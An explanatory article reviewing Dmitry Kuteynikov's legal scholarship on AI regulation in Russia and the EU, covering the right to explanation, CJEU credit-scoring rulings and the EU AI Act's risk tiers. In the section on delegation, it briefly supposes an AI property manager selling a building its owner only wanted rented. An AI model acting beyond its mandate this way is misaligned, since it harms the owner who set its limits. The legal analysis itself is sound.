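# Dmitry Kuteynikov on legal regulation of AI in Russia and the EU

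## Kuteynikov's career and his comparison of national AI rules

Dmitry Leonidovich Kuteynikov is a Russian legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence. His main publications on AI appeared between 2020 and 2024. They compare Russian law with foreign law, above all with the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Russia had no general AI statute in those years. Lawyers there worked with ordinary civil and data protection law and a handful of government plans, and much of Kuteynikov's writing is about how well these cover AI.

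Kuteynikov holds a candidate of legal sciences degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD. In 2020 he was a senior lecturer in constitutional and municipal law at Kutafin Moscow State Law University, and by 2022 he was an associate professor there. By 2024 he headed a laboratory on social and legal approaches to AI and robotics at Tyumen State University in western Siberia.

He wrote all his main works on AI with co-authors, so the views in them are shared. His most frequent co-author is Osman Izhaev, who in 2022 was deputy director of Kutafin University's Business Law Institute. Sergey Zenin, then a vice-rector at Tyumen, and Valerian Lebedev, a professor of constitutional law at Kutafin, joined them for a project on legal models for how people interact with autonomous machines. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state body, funded the project (no. 18-29-16193).

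The largest work to come out of it is a 130-page monograph by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2022), *Искусственный интеллект и право* ("Artificial Intelligence and Law"). The same four authors published its comparison of countries as an article, *Ключевые подходы к правовому регулированию использования систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Key approaches to the legal regulation of artificial intelligence", 2022), and wrote another article on face recognition and similar technology. Kuteynikov's other main works are a 2020 article on explaining automated decisions, a 2023 article on the draft EU AI Act, and a study of liability for harm by Izhaev and Kuteynikov (2024), *Системы искусственного интеллекта и внедоговорная гражданско-правовая ответственность* ("Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability").

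### The historical argument

The monograph begins with how law reacted to new technology during the industrial revolutions. Its main case is England between 1760 and 1830, when machines moved production from households to factories. Owners hired women and children, who were cheap and could not organize. Children worked 14 to 16 hours a day, sometimes 18. The state mostly did not intervene, on the principle of laissez-faire.

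Parliament's first moves did little to protect these workers. In 1795 it lifted an old rule that had let parishes expel newcomers and had kept workers from moving to where factories needed them. In 1799 it banned trade unions. Protection began with the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, which required employers to improve working conditions, clothe their child workers, teach them about safety and limit their hours. Further factory acts followed in 1819, 1833, 1844, 1847 and 1850, and rules that had started in textile mills spread to the rest of manufacturing.

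Kuteynikov and colleagues conclude that technology raised living standards despite state policy. They acknowledge that economic historians disagree about how much ordinary people gained before 1850. They find the evidence for rising real incomes convincing, but add that most of the benefit went to people who already owned capital. In Germany, their second case, workers' unions grew from about 25,000 members in 1875 to 47,000 two or three years later. Chancellor Bismarck, afraid of revolution, introduced insurance against sickness (1883), accidents (1884), and disability and old age (1889).

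The English dates support the claim that law came late, since the 1802 act followed the first factories by some forty years. They are weaker evidence for regulating AI early. A ban on unions is itself state intervention, so the legislature seems to have served employers sooner than workers rather than done nothing. England and Germany both acted under pressure, so neither case shows what early regulation would have done.

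The authors also see a break with the past, because earlier inventions were tools that people used, whereas some machines now choose between alternatives on their own. Autonomy matters in law only when the machine's actions have legal consequences, as they do for a driverless car in traffic but not for a robot vacuum cleaner.

### What counts as an AI system

"Artificial intelligence" can mean a field of science, a set of methods or a piece of software. Kuteynikov and colleagues use the third meaning because law governs people's dealings with particular products. They leave aside general AI, meaning machines with cognitive abilities at least equal to people's. In 2022 they considered such machines beyond the reach of existing science.

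To define AI, they start from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who sort definitions into four kinds: systems that think like people, act like people, think rationally or act rationally. They choose rational action, arguing that likeness to people is a poor test because the human mind is still poorly understood. An observer can measure rational action by how well the system does its task. A car's driving system, for example, passes if it takes the passenger from A to B on terms acceptable to the passenger and to other road users. Rational action also suits legal purposes because the law deals with what a system did and doesn't need a theory of how it thinks.

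They then quote official definitions at length, from US defense legislation, the draft EU AI Act, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe and Russia's own strategy. The American text contains five definitions, some based on likeness to humans and one on rational action. The European Commission's draft covered software that uses any of the methods listed in an annex and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Russia's 2019 strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions, with results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. By their own test, the Russian definition is weak because it relies on likeness to people.

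They propose legislating about "AI systems" because "algorithm" is too broad a term, and "robot" and "drone" are too narrow, since an AI system needs no body. They say a statute should name the ability to learn and to act autonomously as the key features. Instead of the statute listing every technique, officials or industry bodies could keep the list in a register and update it as the technology changes.

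In 2024, Izhaev and Kuteynikov used a simpler definition: a technical system that, for tasks set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. This is close to the OECD's wording. It doesn't mention learning or autonomy, so it covers more systems. For example, a program that recommends loans by fixed rules would seem to fit this definition but probably would not have met the 2022 one.

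### Europe, the United States and China

Kuteynikov and his co-authors compare AI rules in the EU, the United States, China and Russia as of late 2021 and early 2022. They assume that legislators weigh two aims, protecting human rights and encouraging innovation, and that pursuing either can undermine the other.

The EU took a risk-based approach, in which requirements grow stricter as a system poses more danger to people's rights and safety. The European Commission considered options ranging from a voluntary certificate to binding requirements for every AI system, and settled on binding rules matched to risk, with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. Under its draft, a system that manipulates vulnerable people would be illegal, one that helps a court decide cases would have to meet requirements before sale, and a low-risk one would face no new binding rules. Member states meanwhile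 passed narrower laws, many of them on driverless cars. Belgium and Denmark allowed road tests, and Lithuania allowed cars to run with nobody inside.

Kuteynikov and colleagues like the breadth of the European model, which protects people in every field where AI is used. But they worry that too many requirements could slow the industry and eventually leave citizens poorer. They also worry that two sets of rules might cover the same conduct, since companies would still have to obey the EU's data protection law.

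The United States had no general AI law. Members of Congress introduced 50 bills mentioning AI in 2017–2018 and 175 in 2019–2020, but only seven became law, on unrelated matters such as the budget, research centers and defense. In November 2020 the White House told agencies to avoid new rules, or to use pilot programs and voluntary standards, if existing law was enough or the costs of new law outweighed the benefits. The authors interpret this as a deliberate policy of regulating problems as they arise.

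Existing law could still be used against AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook a record $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' data. Its case against Everalbum, a photo storage company, bears more directly on AI. The company had promised to apply face recognition only to users who agreed. According to the commission, it turned the feature on by default for nearly all accounts until April 2019 and used customers' photos to build a face recognition service for businesses. In the settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the photos and the models it had trained on them. The authors expected the case to guide the whole industry, because any developer may find that it has trained a model on data it had no right to use.

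They credit the American approach with a low barrier to entry. Its drawback is that courts and agencies learn from accidents, so many people may suffer harm before there are enough decisions to prevent the next case.

China's State Council published a plan in July 2017 to make the country the world's center of AI innovation by 2030. The authors find that China put new systems into public use faster than Europe or America, including driverless cars in marked zones and automated internet courts. They attribute this to central direction, although private companies and local governments do most of the work. But they warn that in an authoritarian state, privacy depends more on the decisions of officials than on independent courts, and the government can intervene in private companies almost without limit.

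These conclusions are predictions based on reasoning. The comparison includes no figures on how much European rules would cost a company or how often people in the United States suffer harm that a European-style law would have prevented.

### The Russian instruments of 2019 to 2021

Russia's policy grew out of a national program for the digital economy. Four documents followed, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

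President Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence by decree in October 2019. It runs to 2030, and its directions for lawmaking include better access to data, simpler testing of new systems, technical standards and ethical rules, but not liability for harm.

Russia's July 2020 law on experimental legal regimes took effect in 2021. It allows the government to let companies test an innovation with some ordinary rules relaxed, in fields including medicine, transport, finance and public administration. Other countries call this a regulatory sandbox. By the time of the monograph, more than 70 organizations had applied and three proposals had received positive assessments, one from Yandex for driverless cars and two for cargo and survey drones. Izhaev and Kuteynikov counted 12 regimes in operation by early 2024.

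In August 2020 the government approved a Concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024, to guide federal ministries in drafting rules. The voluntary 2021 Code of Ethics covers aspects of the design and use of AI that statutes and technical regulations do not address.

The monograph examines the Concept most closely. In it, the government listed legal problems that AI raises, including liability, the "delegation" of decisions to machines and the difficulty of fully explaining some decisions. It then set out tasks for lawmakers. Kuteynikov and colleagues found that the tasks do not match the problems. No task deals with transparency and accountability, although the government had listed unexplained decisions as a problem. No task settles what AI regulation should cover. Other tasks, such as easing exports, address none of the listed problems.

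Kuteynikov and his co-authors are most concerned about the Concept's gap on transparency. They argue that no state should let AI systems take legally binding decisions until it has dealt with opacity, because a person who cannot see why a system decided against them cannot judge the decision or meaningfully appeal against it. This criticism of the Concept is sound, but they judge Russia largely by whether a planning document is coherent, whereas they judge the other three jurisdictions by how they balance rights and innovation.

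The monograph also describes Russia's policy up to 2025 as "non-interference," meaning that the state would study the results of the experiments before legislating. It uses the same Russian word for the laissez-faire of the English factory age. The Russian policy has one advantage over laissez-faire, since its experiments are meant to produce evidence for later laws.

In 2024 Izhaev and Kuteynikov judged that the Russian acts were mostly conceptual or concerned with ethics, and that none improved the general rules on liability. That is a fair description of the strategy, the Concept and the code. It fits the law on experimental regimes less well, because that law is a binding statute and, as they say, has greatly influenced the industry. Their judgement also predates the framework bill on AI that Russia's digital ministry opened to public comment in March 2026, as the law firm KKMP reported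 in *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026).

Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2022) add Britain to the comparison in *Неприкосновенность частной жизни в условиях использования систем искусственного интеллекта* ("Privacy in the Realm of Artificial Intelligence Systems"). The campaign group Liberty challenged the use of live face recognition by the police in South Wales, losing in 2019 but winning on appeal in 2020. The appeal court found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and that the police had not checked the software for racial or sexual bias. The government then revised its code of practice for surveillance cameras. In Russia, according to the paper, the state was installing face recognition systems at federal and regional level with no specific rules to limit it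 beyond the constitution and general legislation, and the courts mainly protected the interests of the state.

Kuteynikov and colleagues recommend a risk-based approach for Russia at the end of the monograph, though its comparative chapter does not choose a model. Their approach would classify systems by their technical characteristics, context of use and degree of autonomy, as well as by the danger they pose to human rights. They expect this to help companies work out in advance which group a product belongs to. It could easily make this harder, since developers would have to weigh four factors, which leaves more room for dispute than looking up a use on a list.

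## The right to an explanation of automated decisions

In *Алгоритмическая прозрачность и подотчетность* ("Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability", 2020), Kuteynikov and three colleagues ask what an organization should have to tell people when a computer makes a decision about them. They compare EU and American law on this question, then look for an answer in Russian law. Two years later, the same four authors criticized Russia's Concept for its gap on transparency.

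### The black box problem

With some algorithms, nobody can reliably reconstruct how the program reached a particular decision. This "black box" problem matters to lawyers when the decision has legal consequences, or when an official relies on the program's output to make such a decision, because it undermines the right to appeal.

One example in the article is a program that judges in some US states used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. According to the article, an independent check found that the program gave dark-skinned people risk scores almost twice as high as other people's, and the company behind it would not explain its scoring. The check, by the news organization ProPublica, had a narrower finding, which was that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones.

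The article treats a company's secrecy about its method and developers' inability to explain a result as one problem, although they call for different remedies. The company in this case kept its method secret, and a court can end that secrecy by ordering disclosure. Such an order achieves little where even the developers cannot explain the result.

In another of its examples, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google showed advertisements for well-paid jobs to men six times as often as to women. A woman who never sees these advertisements has no reason to ask for an explanation, so a right to one would do little to help her.

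### Two readings of the GDPR

In the EU, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller (the organization that decides how to use the data) to tell people about such decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

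Scholars disagreed about how much information controllers must disclose. The article cites Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, among others, for a broad reading, under which controllers must disclose the full logic of a decision, including technical details. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi defended a narrow reading, under which controllers need only describe in general terms, before any decision, how the algorithm works.

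Supporters of the narrow reading point out that the GDPR never specifies what information a person must receive. They also rely on the word "solely" in Article 22. A company can have an employee sign off on the computer's result and then argue that the article doesn't apply.

Kuteynikov and his co-authors found evidence both for and against a right to an explanation. Most member states had not written a duty of detailed explanation into national law, but an EU working party on data protection had said that token human involvement does not release a company from its duties. The authors concluded that the text, read literally, did not oblige controllers to disclose technical details, and that practice would settle the matter.

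They left out Recital 71 of the GDPR's preamble, which is important evidence for the other side. It says that safeguards should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Article 22 lists only the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. A preamble creates no duties of its own, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

Kuteynikov and colleagues prefer a position between the two readings. They draw on a 2019 study for the European Parliament, which found that disclosing a whole algorithm takes a lot of resources and does little to explain a decision. The study recommended explaining individual decisions instead, for example by showing which variables determined the result. Kuteynikov and colleagues interpret the European approach as treating disclosure of the code as a last resort, for when nothing else can explain the decision.

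### The American patchwork

In 2020, the United States had no federal law on algorithmic transparency. People had to rely on separate anti-discrimination laws for housing, credit and other fields. The authors note that legislators wrote these laws with human prejudice in mind, so the laws offer incomplete protection against automated decisions.

The article wrongly says that the Fair Housing Act requires lenders to tell applicants which factors led to a refusal. That act bans discrimination in housing, including home loans, but the duty to give reasons for refusing credit comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the article also mentions. In their 2022 monograph, Kuteynikov and colleagues attribute the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act alone.

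The monograph also updates the American material. A bill in Congress and another in California would have required companies to assess the impact of their automated systems, but both had failed. Colorado had banned insurers from using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. RealPage, which matched prospective tenants against criminal records, had paid $3 million for failing to take reasonable steps to keep its reports accurate.

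This patchwork of laws leaves many decisions uncovered, but the laws that do apply can be quite specific. For example, an American who is refused a bank loan has a right to know the reasons. The authors found no equivalent right in Russian law.

### Article 16 and a refused loan

Article 16 of Russia's personal data law bans decisions with legal consequences that are based solely on automated processing of personal data. It makes exceptions where the person consents in writing or a federal law allows it. The authors point out that this leaves the list of permitted cases open, because parliament can add more. The organization making the decision must explain the procedure and the possible legal consequences, and let the person object.

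Kuteynikov and his co-authors argue that explaining a procedure is not the same as giving reasons, and that the right to object is of little use without reasons. They therefore propose a right to full and accessible information about the logic of the decision. The organization would have to explain what caused the result, but not necessarily disclose its code.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan and consents in writing to an automated decision, and the bank's program refuses her. Under Article 16 as the authors read it, the bank must tell her that a program scores applicants on their income and credit history, that a low score means refusal, and that she may object. She guesses that her income was the problem and sends proof of her salary. But the program gave her a low score because her credit file wrongly showed an old loan as unpaid. Under the proposed right, the bank would have to tell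 her that the loan had lowered her score, and she could send proof that she had repaid it.

The refusal in the example is easy to explain because a single entry caused it. When a model combines hundreds of variables, none of which is decisive alone, any short explanation of its decision will be approximate. The authors do not say how accurate an explanation must be or who should check it.

They also object to the law's term, "automated processing of personal data". It describes an activity, but what needs regulating is a technology. It leaves out non-personal data, which these systems also analyze. And processing data doesn't imply making a final decision, so readers may think that a human decides. They prefer "automated decision-making system", which they say has proved effective abroad. That argument is weak, because the fullest definition they quote comes from the California bill that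 failed.

Their second objection also counts against their own recommendation that Russia follow the European approach and regulate through data protection law. They favor that law because it covers every field of life, but it would still cover only personal data. By 2022 they had partly changed their minds about the European model. In the monograph, they write that the GDPR is not the right act to regulate algorithmic transparency fully, and they expect the EU to do so in a separate law on AI. For Russia, they still recommend wider rights to information for people whose data a system uses.

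### Delegating decisions to machines

The monograph also discusses when people should be able to hand legally significant decisions to an AI system at all. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous machines, but the EU later dropped the idea. Kuteynikov and colleagues note that the law can make almost anything a legal person, and has done so with rivers, ships and sacred texts, so they see the question as whether society needs AI systems to have that status.

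They find no such need in copyright, citing two Chinese cases over texts written with software. The Beijing Internet Court held that a report had no author because no human had created it, but still gave the software's user some rights in it. In the other case, the court protected an article by the technology company Tencent because its staff had chosen the data, template and style. Both courts settled their disputes without treating the software as a person.

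Delegation is a harder case. The authors imagine an AI system that manages property and sells a building to maximize profit, although the owner only wanted to rent it out. If the law treats the system as a tool, its actions count as the owner's and the sale stands. They expect this risk to discourage owners from using such systems.

They propose letting owners register a system as an agent with limited powers. A public register would list what the system may do, much as a charter does for a company, and deals outside those powers would at first be void. The system would have limited legal personality and always act for a person or organization.

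This would protect the owner at the expense of the other party. A buyer could lose the building because of an entry in a register, so buyers would have to check the system's powers before every deal. One advantage of the proposal over a right to explanation is that a court can check a sale against a list of powers without knowing why the system made the sale. But the proposal wouldn't help the woman who was refused a loan, since the bank's program had the power to refuse her.

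On transparency, the monograph discusses the draft EU AI Act, which would require high-risk systems to have representative training data, technical documentation, automatic logs and instructions. Human supervisors would have to be able to override or stop these systems. Most of this information would go to regulators and the organization using the system. The draft requirements that the monograph describes do not give the person affected a right to an explanation.

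Kuteynikov and colleagues found less in Russia. The government's Concept proposed a way to review AI decisions, but only in public administration. The voluntary Code of Ethics says that people should be able to cancel a system's legally significant decisions where this is reasonable. The authors call relying on self-regulation alone a big risk for the state.

### What the EU courts decided

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has since answered much of the question that the 2020 article left open. Its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked about the factors and their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients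 made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

The judgment narrows the loophole the authors had described, because a company cannot avoid Article 22 simply by leaving the last step to someone else. It does not close the loophole completely, because a score may not play the "determining role" on which the ruling depends if bank staff really weigh it against other evidence.

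A second case dealt with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too low. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

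If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

Kuteynikov and his co-authors were right that the GDPR does not oblige a company to give people the technical details and that practice would settle the matter. But they underestimated how much explanation the existing text already required. The CJEU's solution is close to the right they proposed for Russia. In the loan example, an EU lender would have to tell the applicant that it had used the record of the unpaid loan, and how.

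### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the adopted EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

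Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve the refusal. It also applies whether or not the data are personal, which addresses the authors' second objection to the Russian term. However, it covers only uses on the act's high-risk list. The trade body Leaseurope confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so the loan example would be covered.

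Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained in a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. As of December 2026, a borrower who is refused a loan in the EU still has to rely on the GDPR.

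### The Russian debate since 2020

Russian scholars have continued to look for a right that does not require disclosing code. Yuliya Kharitonova of Lomonosov Moscow State University, who cites the 2020 article, argues in *Legal Means of Providing the Principle of Transparency of the Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that demands for full disclosure are groundless. She proposes mandatory audits, along with rights to refuse automated processing and to object to its results. Kuteynikov and his co-authors would presumably reply that people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can object to it.

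Elvira Talapina of the Institute of State and Law in Moscow puts more weight on understanding. In *Прозрачность алгоритмов искусственного интеллекта* ("Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms", 2025), she sums up the duty to inform consumers as "know + understand", because a company can satisfy a formal duty by overwhelming people with information. She says transparency begins with people always knowing that an algorithm is being used on them. This would help in cases like the Google advertisements, where the people affected don't know there is anything to question.

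Talapina also distinguishes explaining how a system works from explaining a particular result, and rules that apply before a decision from rules that apply after it. In these terms, Kuteynikov and colleagues read Article 16 as providing for an explanation of the process, while the right they propose would cover the result. Talapina thinks fundamentally new rules are needed because neither private nor public law currently solves the problem. Her cases include the Netherlands, where a risk model led to false fraud accusations against parents receiving childcare benefits.

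Above all, Talapina wants people to keep the choice of whether to use AI. Article 16 gives them a version of this choice by requiring written consent, but a borrower may have little choice if every lender uses a scoring program.

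## Risk levels and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

In their 2022 monograph, Kuteynikov and his co-authors expected the EU to regulate algorithms in a separate law on AI. Kuteynikov and Izhaev examined that law in *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), while EU lawmakers were still negotiating it. Three versions existed by then: the Commission's proposal of April 2021, the Council's text of December 2022 and the Parliament's text of June 2023. Kuteynikov and Izhaev work mainly from the Parliament's version. They support stricter requirements for riskier systems but argue that risk cannot be the only criterion.

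The draft covered providers anywhere in the world if they intended their system's output to be used in the EU. It also covered importers, distributors and deployers, but not people using AI for private purposes.

### The four risk groups

The draft sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and low-risk groups.

Prohibited uses included social scoring, real-time biometric identification in public places, predicting whether a particular person will commit an offence, and building face databases from images gathered indiscriminately online or from security cameras. Police, border guards, schools and employers could not use emotion recognition. The draft also banned systems that influenced people subliminally or manipulated them deliberately, if this led to an uninformed decision and substantial harm. The Commission's first version had counted only physical and psychological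 harm, which the authors call too narrow because manipulation can also do financial or social harm.

Their main objection is that the draft did not define "subliminal techniques". They give the example of smart glasses that openly show the wearer pictures and videos and play music, while covertly reading the wearer's emotions from eye movements, heartbeat, blood pressure, skin conductivity and the brain's electrical activity. If the wearer then made a harmful decision, it would be hard to establish whether the glasses had used a subliminal technique and whether it had caused the decision.

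The paper could have made more of this example. The wearer sees and hears everything that influences them, and only the measurements are hidden. A definition limited to images too brief to notice would therefore not cover the glasses.

The adopted Act doesn't define the term either, but it also bans deceptive techniques, so a regulator who can show deception doesn't have to prove that anything was subliminal. The Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe subliminal techniques as operating beyond a person's consciousness, and the ban can apply even if nobody intended to change the person's behavior. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the test as requiring that the technique appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a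 decision they would not otherwise have made. This provides some of the clarity the authors wanted, but it is still just as hard to prove what the wearer of the glasses would otherwise have decided.

The article misdescribes the ban on exploiting people's age or disability by equating such exploitation with classifying people by protected attributes. A sales program can exploit the confusion of elderly customers without classifying anyone. The European Commission lists a separate ban on using biometric data to infer attributes such as political opinion or sexual orientation.

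The draft identified high-risk systems through two annexes. One listed EU product laws, and so covered AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The other listed eight sensitive areas of use, including education, critical infrastructure and biometrics. Besides meeting the data, documentation and oversight requirements described in the monograph, providers had to manage risks throughout the system's life and register it in an EU database. High-risk systems also needed an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights. The Parliament then narrowed the group so that a system used in a sensitive area would count as high-risk only if it significantly threatened life, safety or fundamental rights.

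Before selling a high-risk system, the provider had to complete a conformity assessment. In most cases it could check its own compliance. In the rest, a notified body (an outside organization accredited for such checks) would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation.

Kuteynikov and Izhaev welcome both the narrow group and the reliance on providers' own checks because they expect these to help business and innovation. They add that a company could volunteer for an outside check and advertise the result. The article has no figures on costs or the reliability of internal checks, and it cites scholars who think effective verification needs an independent audit. Some of these scholars audited the ethics of AI at the drug company AstraZeneca and found that the main difficulties were ordinary management problems.

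The high-risk group did stay small. When preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The adopted Act also keeps a version of the Parliament's filter. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system in a sensitive area can be left out of the high-risk group if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgement. A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

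The law relies even less on outside checks than the authors had expected. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems in the sensitive areas other than biometrics must use internal control, with no notified body involved. The authors thought companies might volunteer for an official outside check, but this rule removes that option, although a company can still hire a private auditor. The Commission can later require notified bodies in these areas.

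Limited-risk systems had to meet transparency requirements. Providers had to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI system, and deepfakes needed labels, with exceptions for obvious art or humor. For low-risk systems, the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

The authors find this insufficient because what people have heard about an AI system strongly affects how they perceive it and how it affects them. Overly positive advertising can make users less careful. The authors want companies to write understandable rules of use that warn of possible harm, and to show such warnings in the interface. The adopted transparency rules require companies to tell users that a chatbot is a machine, but not that its advice may be wrong or that relying on it may do harm.

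### Why risk groups are not enough

Kuteynikov and Izhaev first argue that risk groups quickly become outdated, so lawmakers have to keep revising the classification as technology changes. The Commission's 2021 text had no separate rules for foundation models or general-purpose AI systems, which came into wide use in late 2022. The article mentions a proposal by other scholars to assess risk scenarios and then test whether the requirements are proportionate. Kuteynikov and Izhaev think this could help, but doubt that any division by risk alone would be enough.

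Their second argument is that the law needs requirements for development, deployment and use. The draft placed most duties on whoever brought a system to market. But companies usually sell access to the most powerful foundation models through a paid interface, known as an API. Their customers build products on these models without access to the full source code, the training data or the computers the models run on, so they cannot answer for everything that goes into their products.

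They also expected foundation models to lead to autonomous agents that could take legally significant actions on a person's behalf. Requirements should therefore vary by risk, life-cycle stage and degree of autonomy. Some systems would have to be tested in a regulatory sandbox before sale, some would need an independent audit, and others would need only an internal check.

A hypothetical hiring tool shows what the three criteria add. One company trains a large model and sells access to it through an interface. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

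A model's risk depends on its use. Drafting a shop's newsletter poses little danger, but ranking job applicants with the same model can keep someone from getting a job. Who should do what depends on the stage of the system's life cycle. If a hiring tool ranks women lower for technical jobs because of patterns in the model's training data, only the model company can examine that data, but the software firm can test the rankings and the employer can compare them with the applications. The checks also depend on the tool's autonomy. Under the proposed scheme, a tool that rejects applicants by itself might need an outside audit, while one that suggests a shortlist to a recruiter might need only an internal check.

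The authors don't say how many levels of autonomy there should be or how to combine the criteria. They cite a 2022 Chinese white paper that proposes three levels of autonomy and three of risk. With the authors' own three life-cycle stages, that would make 27 combinations. A regulator could treat many of these alike, but a company would still have to work out which one applied to it.

The adopted Act applies the first criterion and much of the second to the hiring tool. Employment is on the list of sensitive areas, and a tool that profiles applicants cannot use the low-risk exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the model company must give the software firm enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes the type and origin of the training data and how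 the company selected it. The software firm takes over these duties only if it adapts the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Autonomy does not change the tool's risk group, since both versions profile applicants, but it can matter for the underlying model. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and ability to use other software can be decisive in designating it as posing systemic risk, a category with stricter duties. The Act has no separate category for AI agents.

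The hiring tool also shows a weakness in the paper's second argument. The software firm cannot bear all the duties, as the paper argues, but that does not make market entry the wrong trigger, because the model company also enters a market when it starts selling access. Under the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, providing access through an interface counts as placing a model on the market.

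### How the three drafts treated foundation models

EU institutions disagreed about whether to regulate the model, the product built on it, or neither separately.

| Text | Foundation models | General-purpose AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No separate rules | Ordinary risk groups |
| Council, December 2022 | No separate rules | Additional requirements |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Separate requirements | Ordinary risk groups |
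| Adopted Act, 2024 | Separate requirements, stricter for models with systemic risk | Ordinary risk groups |

The Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable harm, use vetted data and keep technical documents for ten years. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose details of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The authors cite a Stanford University study that scored leading foundation models on twelve of the draft's requirements. Compliance ranged from 25% to 75%, and the authors conclude that companies could realistically meet most or all of them.

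They were less impressed by a proposal from The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit. It suggested three tiers: more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, about 14 providers of foundation models and about 10 of the most advanced ones. Providers in the top tier would undergo internal and external audits, stay in regular contact with the EU's planned AI Office and be fully transparent. Kuteynikov and Izhaev object that three tiers are too few and that the scheme depends too much on the technology of the time.

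Their own alternative has separate requirements for models, which account for the different companies involved at each stage, and risk-based requirements for general-purpose systems. The most advanced systems would face more extensive rules. This is close to the Parliament's text. But they don't say how to determine which systems are the most advanced, whereas The Future Society at least estimated how many companies each tier would contain.

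The EU divides general-purpose models into only two tiers, based on the computing power used to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

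The authors' objection to The Future Society applies here too, since better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less computing. Lawmakers anticipated this in Article 51, which requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary and lets it designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026.

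### The authors' proposals and the adopted rules

The EU adopted the authors' most basic proposal, separate rules for models and systems, and part of their life-cycle approach. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, and must keep its documentation up to date afterwards. Market entry still matters, however, because the Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out.

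Kuteynikov and Izhaev thought independent audits and licensing might eventually be necessary for the most powerful systems and foundation models. The Act requires neither for general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behavior in tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They do much of this checking themselves and do not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

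The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes somewhat closer to what the authors wanted. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets its obligations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

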